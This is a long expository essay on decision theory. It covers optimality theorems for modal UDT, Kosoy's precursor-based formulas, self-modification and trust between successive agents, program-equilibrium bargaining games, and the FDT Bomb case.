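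Modal UDT with this axiom, the *strengthened agent*, faces the same two buttons. It first looks for a proof that left pays $20. If there were one, the agent would press left and get $20, since true axioms prove only true things. But left pays every agent $10, so there is no such proof. It then looks for a proof that right pays $20. This follows from φ, so the agent presses right and gets $20.

The same argument works for any number of actions. The list guarantees that the agent can prove what the best action yields, so the search will go no further than that outcome. It can't stop earlier at a better outcome, because the agent would then get that outcome, and no action yields anything better.

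This depends on the universe computing what the *basic* agent does. The strengthened agent has an axiom that the basic agent lacks, so the universe's result doesn't change when the strengthened agent presses right. The missing fact can't be found within PA. If PA could prove that the basic agent presses left, it could prove that right pays $20, and the basic agent would press right.

The same repair works in the anti-Newcomb problem. If Omega simulates the basic agent, the basic agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A modal UDT player with the extra axiom that this simulated agent takes one box can prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, so it takes both. If Omega instead simulates an agent with the new axiom, that agent takes one box for $1,000,000, and a player with a further axiom can get $1,000 more. Each agent gets $1,000 less than some better-informed agent when Omega simulates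 it, but still more than the $1,000 that Kosoy's XDT gets.

### The order of the quantifiers

The theorem shows that for every problem, some axiom makes modal UDT optimal, but the axiom can depend on the problem. No single axiom makes it optimal on every problem, because modal UDT with any particular axiom φ is itself a decision theory and so has its own evil problem, where it gets the second-best outcome. A different axiom would make modal UDT optimal on that problem, but the agent with that axiom has an evil problem too.

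This makes the theorem compatible with the impossibility results, but also much weaker than uniform optimality. The first version of the theorem in effect gives the agent the answers in advance, so success shows little more than that the agent can find the answer it needs and doesn't reason its way out of using it. The 5-and-10 problem shows that this isn't trivial for agents that search for proofs. But on extensional problems, a simpler agent could do as well. Benson-Tilsen notes that when payoffs depend only on actions, an agent could find the correct payoffs by looking for proofs about what arbitrary policies would earn, without reasoning about itself. Modal UDT reasons about its own choice because its designers wanted to understand agents that can recognize other copies of themselves by deduction, an ability the theorem doesn't test in general.

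A later simplification makes the answer key less specific. Many of the facts that PA can't prove are about searches that fail. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, and no search for a proof would fail. So if any search fails, PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. This is an instance of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states as saying that no sufficiently strong mathematical theory can prove its own consistency.

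One can add "PA is consistent" as an axiom, then the stronger statement that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency, and so on through a sequence of ever stronger consistency statements. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that these are the only extra axioms modal UDT needs. A strong enough statement in the sequence settles every formula that provability logic can use to describe a particular universe, including the payoff of each action. The designer therefore needs to know in advance only how strong a statement to add, not what the payoffs are. But no single statement is strong enough for every problem, because modal UDT with any given one still has an evil problem.

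The basic agent can need this help even when nobody is simulating it. Suppose left pays $20 if PA is consistent and $10 if it isn't, while right pays $10 if PA is consistent and $20 if it isn't. PA is consistent, so left is better. But the basic agent presses right:

- If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including the first thing the agent checks, which is whether left pays $20. The agent would therefore press left.
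- So if the agent presses right, PA must be consistent, and right pays $10. PA can prove this much.
- To prove that left pays $20, PA would have to prove its own consistency.

The agent therefore takes the $10 that it can prove it will get. Fallenstein mentions this problem in passing, but says that the agent finds no proofs and takes its default action. With the search order above, the agent finds a proof that leads it to press the worse button. If we add the axiom that PA is consistent, modal UDT proves that the left button pays $20 and presses it.

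### Matching a rival

Christiano's version of the theorem needs less than a full list of payoffs. On any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory whose action and outcome can be proved from modal UDT's axioms, provided those axioms are true.

Suppose the axioms prove that the rival presses right and gets $20. Because the problem is provably extensional, they also prove that anyone who presses right, including modal UDT, gets $20. Modal UDT will find this proof when its search reaches $20, unless it has already stopped at an action that pays at least as much. It doesn't need to know what any other action pays, or even whether the rival's action is the best one available.

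This version suggests a standard for comparing theories, under which an agent does badly only if a rival still beats it after the agent has learned what the rival does. The reasoning appears in a comment on the evil problems, apparently by Christiano, who calls the standard his own proposal. He was discussing a case where a CDT agent beats a UDT agent because the problem depends on what UDT does. The CDT agent has to think for longer because it must first work out the UDT agent's choice. He thought it unsurprising that an agent who thinks for longer does better, and he wouldn't expect a UDT agent with ten years to think to match a CDT agent with eleven. If someone tells the UDT agent what the CDT agent decided, it can do just as well. On this view, the CDT agent did better because it knew something the UDT agent didn't, not because it was wiser.

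That is a plausible account of a rival who works out which button to press. It is a worse fit for the agent that always presses right, which doesn't think and wins only because right happens to be the better button. The standard still gives a sensible result here, because a UDT agent who learns that this agent presses right and gets $20 will press right too.

The commenter soon noticed a harder case, a variant of the anti-Newcomb problem. Omega simulates a UDT agent who *has been told* that the CDT agent takes both boxes, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that one. A UDT player who has been told the same thing is in exactly the same situation as the simulated agent, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while the CDT agent takes both and gets $1,001,000. Learning the CDT agent's choice doesn't help the UDT player, because the simulated agent learned it too.

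This case is consistent with the theorem. Applying the theorem requires giving the player axioms that prove the CDT agent gets $1,001,000, and these would also prove that the simulated agent takes one box. If the simulated agent had those axioms, it would take both boxes, which would make the axioms false. So the player must know something true that the simulated agent can't know. The theorem allows this because the axioms are chosen after the problem is fixed. But "do as well as any rival whose choice you know" fails as an everyday standard whenever a predictor can foresee what the agent will be told.

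Christiano also suggested that the difficulty would disappear if agents could randomize in a way that the universe can't observe, and that an optimal theory might then exist. Fallenstein replied with drnickbone's ten-box problem, where Omega needs to know only the probabilities of the agent's choices.

### When others act on proofs about the agent

The theorem covers universes that *run* the agent, but many predictors don't work this way. A predictor might instead study the agent's code and try to prove what it will do. The payoff then depends on what the predictor can prove about the agent as well as on what the agent does. Two agents could press the same button and get different payoffs because PA can prove what one of them does but not what the other does. Such problems aren't extensional, so the proof of the theorem doesn't apply to them.

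Patrick LaVictoire found a simple pair of problems where no modal theory can be optimal on both. In one, the player gets the good outcome if PA proves that it presses left, and in the other, if PA proves that it presses right. An agent that always presses left wins the first, and one that always presses right wins the second. No modal theory can win both, though one would expect a sensible theory to read the rules and press the appropriate button.

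This is because a modal theory can distinguish the two problems only by what PA proves about them. PA can prove that if it were inconsistent, it would prove everything about both problems, and the theory would press the same button in each. Now suppose that a theory won both problems, so that PA proved that the theory presses left in one and right in the other. From these two results, PA could prove its own consistency, which is impossible.

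This obstacle depends on how much the predictor can prove. A comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* points out that one agent can win both problems if the predictor reasons from PA+100, which adds a hundred successive consistency axioms to PA. The agent can act differently depending on whether its search for a proof succeeds. PA can't confirm that a search failed, but a predictor with stronger axioms may be able to.

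Fallenstein gives another example where the basic agent does badly, a variant of the 5-and-10 problem. Pressing right always pays $5. Pressing left pays $10, unless PA proves that the player doesn't press left, in which case it pays nothing. An agent that always presses left gets $10, since PA can't prove the false statement that it doesn't press left. The basic agent presses right and gets $5.

Its reasoning again depends on Löb's theorem. The basic agent can prove that right pays $5, so it would press left only if it had already found a proof that left pays $10 or $5. Suppose PA also proved that pressing left pays nothing. The two proofs about left could both hold only if the agent doesn't press left, so PA would prove that it doesn't. Pressing left would then pay nothing under the rules of the problem. So PA can show that if it proves "if I press left, I get nothing", that statement is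 true, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove it. The agent therefore presses right. Yet PA never proves that the agent doesn't press left, so a player in the agent's place who pressed left would get $10.

Fallenstein finds this more troubling than the evil problems. We have no reason to expect the basic agent to choose well when it can't prove what its actions lead to. Here it has a proof for each action, and no sign that the one about left is misleading. The safeguard against the original 5-and-10 problem is part of the cause. In effect, the agent considers pressing left only in situations where PA has "proved" that it won't, and those are exactly the situations where left yields nothing. Her proof applies to modal UDT with PA alone, but she notes that one could write a similar problem for an agent with stronger axioms.

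### Later attempts

One natural improvement is "escalating" modal UDT, which adds another consistency axiom each time it fails to find a proof, so that its later searches can take account of the earlier failures. LaVictoire conjectured that a predictor with enough consistency axioms could always predict what such an agent would do, and that the agent would do well against it. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* gives counterexamples to both claims. In one of them, the escalating agent does worse than an agent that always takes the same action, which is the kind of agent a good decision theory should most easily match.

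*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* considers what happens when the agent and Omega can each work out what the other will do. One has more computing power, and the other has axioms strong enough to prove that the first one's axioms prove only truths. Proof-based UDT takes one box when these advantages are assigned one way and both boxes when they are swapped. So UDT's choice depends on exactly how the predictor reasons, even in Newcomb's problem, where its supporters count one-boxing as a chief success.

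Other work relaxes the assumption that the agent can search through infinitely many proofs. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources and uses it to show that such agents can still cooperate after reading each other's code. This suggests that the behavior of the idealized agents isn't just a product of their unlimited power. It also means that limiting an agent's computation doesn't by itself remove the traps that depend on Löb's theorem.

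A larger change is to replace proofs with probabilities, so that the agent calculates the expected utility of each action conditional on taking it. But if the agent is certain that it won't take an action, it has to condition on an event with probability zero, which ordinary probability theory leaves undefined. Benson-Tilsen considers having the agent immediately take any action with probability zero, as in playing chicken, but warns that in one framework this might only make the probability infinitesimal. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that UDT still needs a better account of logical counterfactuals.

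*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes a probabilistic approach to the related question of when an agent will preserve its own way of making decisions over time. Earlier work used agents that had to prove that their actions met some criterion, and it ran into serious obstacles from Löb's theorem. The paper instead studies several versions of UDT that maximize expected utility, and sketches conditions under which such agents keep their properties.

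## Judging a theory by whether its builder would choose it

The optimality theorem for modal UDT lets someone choose an axiom to suit each problem. By Kosoy's standard, the correct theory is the one a rational precursor should build. This allows a wider choice than the theorem does, since a precursor may build any agent. In *Identity and quining in UDT*, she tries to turn this standard into a formula that the agent itself can use. When the agent has to choose, it asks what its precursor should have built.

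### Kosoy's formulas

The formulas involve three programs. The precursor *P* outputs a program, the successor *A*, and the universe *U* outputs a number, the utility. *A* has to find the best policy *f*, and then does what *f* says for the input it has received. E[*U* | X] is the utility that *A* expects if it supposes that X is true. The programs leave nothing to chance, so *A* is uncertain only about results that it hasn't computed. The versions differ in what *A* supposes when it evaluates a policy:

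1. Ordinary UDT: E[*U* | *A* acts as *f* says]
2. Precursor version: E[*U* | the program *P* builds acts as *f* says]
3. Lookup-table version: E[*U* | *P* builds a table that lists *f*]
4. Time-limited version: E[*U* | *P* builds a program that waits for time *T*₁ and then runs program π]

Ordinary UDT relies on quining, which is why a UDT agent gets $1,000 less than a two-boxing rival when Omega simulates UDT.

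The precursor version doesn't need quining, because *A* asks only about whatever *P* built. *P* didn't build the UDT agent in Omega's simulation, so the box is full whatever *P* built, and *A* takes both boxes for $1,001,000. The precursor version can go wrong when Omega simulates an agent that uses it. *A* should conclude that nothing *P* builds can affect the simulation. But if *A* has enough computing power, it may suspect that *P* builds agents that use the precursor version. Supposing that *P* built a one-boxer is then evidence that all such agents take one box, including the simulated one, and therefore that the box is full. *A* will take one box if this evidence raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. Kosoy considers this a mistake, because a precursor facing that Omega would do better to build a two-boxer.

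In the lookup-table version, *A* supposes instead that *P* built a bare list of inputs and outputs with "one box" written in it. This gives *A* no evidence about what a reasoning agent would choose, and so none about Omega's simulation.

For an agent with many possible inputs, such a table would be astronomically large, so the time-limited version considers programs instead. This could lead to an endless loop, because the best program might be one that runs the same search. Kosoy avoids the loop by giving *A* a fixed time, *T*₁, for the search and the remaining time to run the program it finds. She also tried choosing a response only to the input actually received. This saves time, but it either fails on problems that require a whole plan or needs quining again.

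An agent that uses the lookup-table or time-limited version should get these results:

| What Omega simulates | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The player that *P* built | One box | $1,000,000 |
| An ordinary UDT agent | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |
| An agent that uses the same formula, whatever *P* builds | Both boxes | $1,000 |

### Supposing that the precursor built something else

In the lookup-table version, *A* has to suppose that *P* built a table. This is false whichever policy the table lists, because *P* built a program that reasons. If *A* doesn't know what *P* built, it can still treat a table as a possibility. But Wei Dai pointed out that a successor with more computing power than its precursor could run the precursor and see what it outputs. *A* would then have to calculate expected utilities on suppositions it knows are false, and ordinary probability theory doesn't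 define those expected utilities.

Kosoy suggested that *A* should calculate these expectations with only as much computing power as *P* had. *P* couldn't simulate itself, so its output would still be uncertain with that much power. *A* could use its extra power to search more policies. She added that she needed to think more about this. Nate Soares thought her formulas didn't address the central problem of how to reason from false premises. Kosoy hoped that seeing how a decision theory uses these probabilities, which were still undefined, would show what properties they need.

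A human precursor adds another difficulty, because a programmer can't write a formal model of herself into an AI. Kosoy planned to replace the programmer with a weighted average over all theories of physics that include the AI's hardware.

A critic objected that quining lets an agent recognize copies of itself and cooperate with them in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas an agent that identifies itself by its origin might defect against an exact copy that someone else built. Kosoy replied that two such agents will cooperate if their precursors are symmetric, because supposing that one precursor built a cooperator implies that the other did too. An agent that uses the time-limited version can also cooperate with an ordinary UDT agent by choosing to run UDT. Her other versions don't seem able to do this, which she took as an argument for the time-limited one.

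But Kosoy also thought that cooperating with a copy isn't always rational from the precursor's point of view. It is rational if Omega copied the successor, or copied the precursor and had it build another successor. If two unrelated builders happened to write the same code, each would have done better to build a defector. In Dai's example, an AI built by humans meets an alien AI in space, and each can choose whether to arm itself. He concluded that, on Kosoy's theory, the human-built AI's choice depends on how strongly it thinks its designer's reasoning correlates with the alien designer's.

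Kosoy later returned to quining in infra-Bayesian physicalism, a branch of her work on learning. Agents in this framework have beliefs about which programs the universe runs. She noted that a theory can have many quines, since two programs can follow the same theory while each contains a description of its own code and not the other's. In the anti-Newcomb problem, the program that Omega simulates does worse than CDT, but another program following the same theory might do as well as CDT, because it can distinguish the simulated code from its own.

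Bob escaped the same way in the discussion of drnickbone's post, but Omega can prevent this next time by simulating Bob's program. So for each anti-Newcomb problem, some follower of the theory may do well, but no single follower does well on all of them. Fallenstein's theorem has the same limitation, with axioms instead of quines.

### What CDT would turn itself into

Kosoy's standard refers to a *rational* precursor, but a precursor needs a decision theory to choose what to build, and precursors with different theories may build different agents. One way to avoid choosing the precursor's theory separately is to require that an agent who follows a theory wouldn't want to switch to any other, even if it could. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a theory is not a strong candidate for the correct theory of rational choice if it implies that its followers should abandon it as soon as possible.

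CDT fails this test. Soares and Fallenstein describe a CDT agent who is about to meet an exact copy of herself in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If she can rewrite herself before the copying, the copy will inherit the change. CDT then recommends rewriting herself to cooperate, because this causes her to get 2 instead of 1. If her only chance to rewrite herself comes after the copying, CDT recommends against it, even though she wants the same things as before, because changing herself no longer changes the copy.

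This matters because Son-of-CDT, the theory CDT agents would choose to replace CDT, is flawed too. It still ignores correlations that existed before the switch. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, applies this to Newcomb's problem. The new agent takes one box if Omega examined her, but both if Omega examined her CDT parent and worked out what the parent would build. Any agents she builds will also treat the moment of her creation as special.

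A CDT agent has a reason to build this exception into her successor. Suppose she rewrites herself at 7:00, and Omega studied her code at 6:59. Nothing she does at 7:00 can affect whether the opaque box is full, so she reasons that a successor who takes both boxes from that Omega will be $1,000 richer than one who takes only the opaque box. But Omega foresees the exception and leaves the opaque box empty. The same applies to an Omega who studies an old copy of her code at 8:00, since the rewrite didn't change that copy.

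Anyone with an agent's original code can exploit this. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher has stolen the code of a wealthy AI and can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. The AI can stop the virus by paying $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only if he is confident, from studying the original code, that the AI will pay. Before he decides, the AI can rewrite itself so that it will never pay.

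An AI that would take this chance is safe, because the researcher would foresee it and not release the virus. A CDT agent doesn't take it. She reasons that the researcher has already modeled her as either refusing in advance or not, and that nothing she does now will change that. If he modeled her as refusing, no virus is coming. Otherwise it is, and paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. If she is sure he modeled her as not refusing, she would even spend $49 million to keep the ability to pay. Choosing a whole policy doesn't help her if she still evaluates policies by their causal effects.

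Kosoy's standard seems to give the better answer here. The researcher has modeled the precursor itself, so the match between its decision and the model's isn't a coincidence, and by her rule the precursor should treat the two decisions as connected.

### A guard and an inmate

Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a theory that agents wouldn't need to abandon. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues that it fails its own test in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies with different roles. Someone copies a deterministic agent, makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate at random, and tells each its role. They can't communicate. In each cell, the inmate's payoff comes first:

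| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

The guard always gets 1 more than an inmate would in the same position, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. An agent who didn't yet know her role would want both copies to cooperate, because that gives an average of 3.5 rather than −0.5.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal version of FDT, an agent imagines changing FDT's output *for the observations she has made*, so the guard imagines changing what FDT recommends to guards. What FDT recommends to inmates is a separate output, and neither output depends on the other, since a function could easily give guards and inmates different answers. The guard therefore treats the inmate's choice as fixed and defects. The inmate reasons the same way, and they end up with 0 and −1.

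In this version of FDT, the guard changes her own recommendation directly and leaves everything it depends on as it was. The change therefore doesn't affect the inmate's recommendation, even if both recommendations come from some deeper computation that the copies share.

A commenter found the solution in a footnote to the FDT paper, where Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, though the difference doesn't matter for the paper's own examples. An agent that chooses a policy can compare "cooperate in either role" with "defect in either role" and pick the first. The post's author accepted this and added a correction. Wei Dai had made the same change to UDT in 2010, so the argument counts against the simpler versions of both theories, not the idea they share.

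### Trust between successive agents

Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which UDT agents would never want to replace themselves. They say that one agent *trusts* another if it wouldn't modify the other given the chance. An agent that trusts all its later selves will keep its decision theory.

Their simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective behavior, meaning what the agent does after making any changes to itself. For each policy that includes self-rewriting, another produces the same behavior without it. The two have the same expected utility, so a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

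This is consistent with Kosoy's claim that a UDT agent would rewrite herself if she saw the anti-Newcomb problem coming, because that problem violates the theorem's assumption. Suppose that Omega simulates an agent with the player's policy but no chance to rewrite herself. If the policy is to take one box unless she can first turn herself into a two-boxer, the player gets $1,001,000. If the policy is to take both boxes, she gets $1,000. The player ends up taking both boxes either way, but the payoffs differ. Demski and colleagues say that any such theorem needs some assumption of fairness, because otherwise the environment could punish agents for staying as they are.

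They aren't satisfied with this theorem, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self. In practice, an agent has to do some new thinking when it meets a new situation, and its earlier self can't predict the result. They therefore turn to UDT 1.0, which chooses a response to one observation at a time.

A UDT 1.0 agent can fail to coordinate with herself. For example, after seeing one side of a coin, she may ask for $10 instead of $20 because she expects her counterpart to ask for $10. Such an agent would have a reason to turn herself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

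Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases by assuming that if one policy is at least as good as another overall, each of its actions also looks at least as good on its own. Under this assumption, UDT 1.0 agents never strictly prefer to rewrite themselves. But the researchers criticize their own proof because the agent trusts itself only because of an unjustified assumption that its decisions are good.

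In another theorem, the agent knows that its later self will follow UDT 1.0 but not what that self will choose. This is closer to what they want, but each rewriting may change only one response. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is, which they compare to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it. They also assume that the agent can reason about its own probabilities without paradox.

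### One CDT agent among TDT agents

Other players can make it worthwhile to build an agent that follows a worse theory. In 2009, Wei Dai described a game in which Omega has built two AIs that run TDT and can't rewrite themselves. The player designs a third. Omega shows its two AIs the third one's code, then picks two of the three at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma. Neither AI knows which of the other two it is facing.

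| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| Defect | 6 | 1 |

Suppose the player submits a CDT agent, which will defect. Each of Omega's TDT agents is equally likely to face the other TDT agent or the CDT agent. The TDT agents make the same choice, so cooperating gets them 5 against each other and 0 against the CDT agent, or 2.5 on average, while defecting gets them 1 against either. They therefore cooperate, and the CDT agent gets 6. If the player submits a TDT agent, everyone cooperates and it gets 5. The player should therefore submit a CDT agent, whichever theory she follows. Dai added that if the stakes were high enough, a TDT agent who had to play in person would want to rewrite herself as something that defects.

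Kosoy said her formulas give the right answer here if the player is the precursor. Omega's AIs cooperate no matter what the precursor builds, so the precursor should build a defector.

One of Yudkowsky's several replies was that Omega's AIs might defect whenever the player submits a CDT agent, to discourage this. She would then get 1 for submitting a CDT agent and 5 for submitting a TDT agent. But this works only on builders who respond to incentives. Another commenter imagined a child born with a random mutation that makes him follow CDT in a world of TDT agents who can't tell him from anyone else. Incentives can't prevent a random mutation, and the child will do better than his neighbors all his life. Dai, who later gave a similar example, didn't think it showed that TDT or UDT was wrong, but he asked how we can know that we aren't in the mutant's position. If we are, he said, we should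 be careful not to become TDT agents or hand our decisions to them.

Yudkowsky also compared the CDT agent to a piece of cardboard with "defect" written on it. TDT agents may go on cooperating if they rarely meet one, but its success doesn't make it more rational than they are. He thought it mattered who had written on the cardboard, because a player who submits a CDT agent expecting the TDT agents to tolerate it is reasoning about their response, and they may take that into account. Dai answered that this is why such a player would want her agent to be indistinguishable from one that had always followed CDT.

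Yudkowsky also suggested that the game falls outside the class of problems TDT is for, because Omega's AIs respond to how the player's choice depends on theirs, not just to the choice itself. He was right about how they respond. If the player submits an AI that works out what Omega's AIs will do and does the opposite, each of Omega's AIs would average 2.5 by cooperating and 3.5 by defecting, so they defect. The submitted AI then cooperates and gets nothing, whereas a TDT agent who cooperates gets 5.

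Excluding the game on these grounds would also exclude many interactions between agents who can read each other's code, because they often respond to such things. TDT's supporters count cooperation between these agents as one of its strengths. This feature also doesn't explain why CDT wins. If an AI's move doesn't depend on what Omega's AIs do, it gets 5 for cooperating and 6 for defecting, whatever theory it follows.

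### Playing against a rock

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses a bargaining game to argue that no agent does best on every problem. Two players each name a whole number of dollars, with a minimum of $1. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets what she named, and otherwise both get nothing. The opponent follows logical decision theory (LDT), an umbrella term for TDT, UDT and FDT.

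A CDT agent does badly against an LDT opponent, which asks for $9 and leaves her $1. An LDT agent playing against the same opponent can average at most $5, because the game is symmetrical and the total is at most $10. But if the player is a rock with "$9" painted on it, the LDT opponent can do no better than to ask for $1, so the rock gets $9.

The argument extends to any agent X:

- **X always asks for $1 against the $9 rock.** Then let X be the opponent. Another X in the player's seat averages at most $5, but the rock gets $9.
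- **X sometimes asks for more than $1 against the $9 rock.** Then let the $9 rock be the opponent. X averages less than $1, but a rock with "$1" painted on it always gets $1.

Either way, something does better than X in one of the two games. The argument requires only that X sometimes meets another X or a rock, so Omega doesn't have to simulate anyone.

A builder can't easily profit by committing to demand $9. According to the post, if an agent turns itself into a $9 rock, or builds a robot that always asks for $9, the LDT opponent will refuse to give in. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* draws a similar distinction for the standard game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. A farmer shouldn't refuse a field's grain because the yield is unfairly low, but an agent shouldn't always give in to a robot designed to insist on $9.

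Arbital says that nobody has derived a formal solution for two LDT agents, but it describes an informal proposal by Yudkowsky. If the responder thinks $5 is fair, she accepts any offer of $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer of *q* dollars with probability (5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01. She accepts $4 about 83% of the time, so a proposer who tries to keep $6 averages just under $5. She accepts $1 about 55% of the time, so a proposer who tries to keep $9 averages about $4.97. The proposer therefore gains nothing by offering less than $5, and two agents with slightly different ideas of fairness still nearly always reach a deal.

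If LDT agents treat designed robots this way, a builder has no reason to make one that demands $9. So by Kosoy's standard, the rock isn't a better design than an LDT agent, even though a natural rock gets more. One commenter on the post made this point and added that the game is unfair, since the opponent gives in to rocks but not to agents who ask for the same amount. The post's author replied that if playing against an LDT agent is an unfair problem, LDT agents shouldn't count as fair agents either.

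The commenter is right about an opponent who cares where a demand came from. A natural rock and a designed robot can both demand $9 and get different amounts, so the game isn't extensional. But suppose the opponent predicts the player's number and asks for the rest. Any player that demands $9 then gets $9, so this game is fair, and the rock still does better than a second copy of the opponent, which averages at most $5. An LDT agent can protect itself from designed rocks by checking their origin, but a game against an opponent that does this is unfair.

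When both players are builders, what each should build depends on what the other builds. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses games in which each player submits a program that can read the others' code. A set of programs is an equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different one. In a prisoner's dilemma, two copies of "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect" are an equilibrium, but so are two programs that always defect. More generally, any achievable payoffs can result from some equilibrium if they are better for each player than the worst the others could force on her. In the bargaining game, two programs that ask for $5 are an equilibrium, and so are one that asks for $9 and one that asks for $1. A rational builder might submit any of these programs, depending on what she expects the other builder to submit.

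## The Bomb case and judging a policy before the facts are known

A builder who doesn't know which predictors and opponents her agent will meet can still give each possibility a probability and choose the policy with the highest expected payoff. Demski proposed this standard in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* and says there that UDT meets it. The standard doesn't require an agent to do as well as every rival on every problem.

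### Scoring a whole policy

Let π be a policy, and let a history *h* be one complete way for events to go, ending in a payoff *u*(*h*). The policy's score is

EU(π) = Σ P(*h* | π) × *u*(*h*)

where the sum covers all histories and P(*h* | π) is the prior probability of *h* if the agent follows π. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* defines *ex ante* expected utility this way. The policy with the highest score can still do terribly in some histories, if they are improbable enough or it gains enough in others.

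Soares and Fallenstein describe a wealthy trading program that assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the program perfectly. He asks it for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and the program would refuse. His message explains all this.

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
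|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $100 million | $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $150 million | $0.6 million |

Refusing is by far the better policy. But among programs that receive the message, those that refuse lose $150 million and those that pay lose $100 million. An EDT agent compares only these programs, so it pays.

Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent who chooses a policy can't score worse than one who updates on each observation and then chooses an act. "Do what an updating agent would do" is itself a policy, so the first agent can pick it whenever it is best.

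The formula doesn't specify how the prediction depends on the policy. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. By ordinary conditional probability, a policy of one-boxing is evidence that the agent is Scottish and the box is full. FDT evaluates a choice by what would change if the agent's algorithm gave a different output. Since this predictor never ran the algorithm, MacAskill expects FDT to recommend taking both boxes. On a causal reading, the answer also depends on the date from which the policy is judged, which is the difficulty Greene found in Gauthier's theory. The conditional-probability and FDT readings agree when the predictor simulates the agent, as in Bomb, the case MacAskill uses against FDT.

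### The Bomb case

A woman must take one of two open boxes. She can see a live bomb in the Left box, and if she takes that box she will burn slowly to death. The Right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her to predict which box she would take. If the simulation took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left, and if it took Left, the predictor left that box empty. The predictor was wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. The woman is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

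FDT tells her to take Left. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), which defends FDT, starts from the premise that the agent and the predictor depend on the same function. If that function returned "Left", the simulation would have taken Left too, and there would be no bomb.

MacAskill thinks this is much less plausible than even the worst advice of CDT or EDT, both of which tell her to pay the $100. It violates his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain of her situation and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff. He adds that a similar principle holds for near-certainty, in reply to anyone who doubts that people can be certain of such things.

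We can score the policies in advance. Suppose that the simulation sees a bomb in Left, and let *D* be the loss, in dollars, that the woman would consider as bad as burning to death.

- **Take Left even if it contains a bomb.** The predictor almost always foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the woman pays nothing. Once in 10²⁴ times she burns. Her average loss is *D* / 10²⁴.
- **Take Right if Left contains a bomb.** The predictor almost always foresees this and plants the bomb, so the woman pays $100. Once in 10²⁴ times Left is empty and she takes it for free. Her average loss is a tiny fraction of a cent under $100.

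The first policy is better unless *D* is more than about $10²⁶. If she counts her death as a loss of $1 billion, the first policy costs her a tenth of a trillionth of a cent on average.

The result depends on the predictor's extraordinary accuracy. If she errs with probability ε, the two policies are equally good when *D* is $100 × (1 − ε) / ε.

| Predictor errs | Loss at which the policies tie |
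|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | $9,900 |
| 1 time in a million | About $100 million |
| 1 time in a trillion trillion | About $10²⁶ |

A woman who values her life at $1 billion should therefore plan to take Right if the predictor is wrong more than about once in ten million predictions.

She could avoid the calculation by saying that no amount of money compares with burning to death, but then she couldn't accept even a tiny added risk of it to save $100. People accept far larger risks of a horrible death whenever they drive across town for a bargain.

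It is hard to fault the arithmetic or to deny that a woman looking at the bomb should pay the $100. The two verdicts rest on different comparisons. Suppose an enormous number of women face this predictor, half with each policy. Nearly all of those who would take Left find it empty and lose nothing. Among the women who see a bomb, nearly all take Right and lose $100, and the very few who take Left die. MacAskill compares only the women who see a bomb, while the policy's score includes all the women.

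### What the simulation sees

MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulated woman sees a bomb, and a commenter on his post points out that this matters. Suppose she sees an empty Left box. She will take it, so the real Left box will also be empty unless the predictor makes a mistake. If the real woman sees a bomb, she knows that the predictor made a mistake and that her response to the bomb didn't influence the prediction. The best policy in this case is to take Left if it is empty and Right if it isn't, so UDT agrees with MacAskill.

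If the simulated woman sees a bomb, the real one can't tell which she is. The commenter thinks a version of MacAskill's argument then works for people who are selfish in a particular way. Such a person reasons that if she is the simulation, her choice won't affect *her*, because she will stop existing as soon as she makes it. If she is real, Left will kill her. So she takes Right. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness because it assigns utilities to histories of the whole world, without marking which person in a history is "me", so in effect it makes an agent care about her copies.

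Someone replied that even this selfish person, before opening her eyes, would want to bind herself to take Left. The commenter agreed, but said that if she hadn't bound herself, she could still call it rational to take Right. The commenter didn't know how to answer her.

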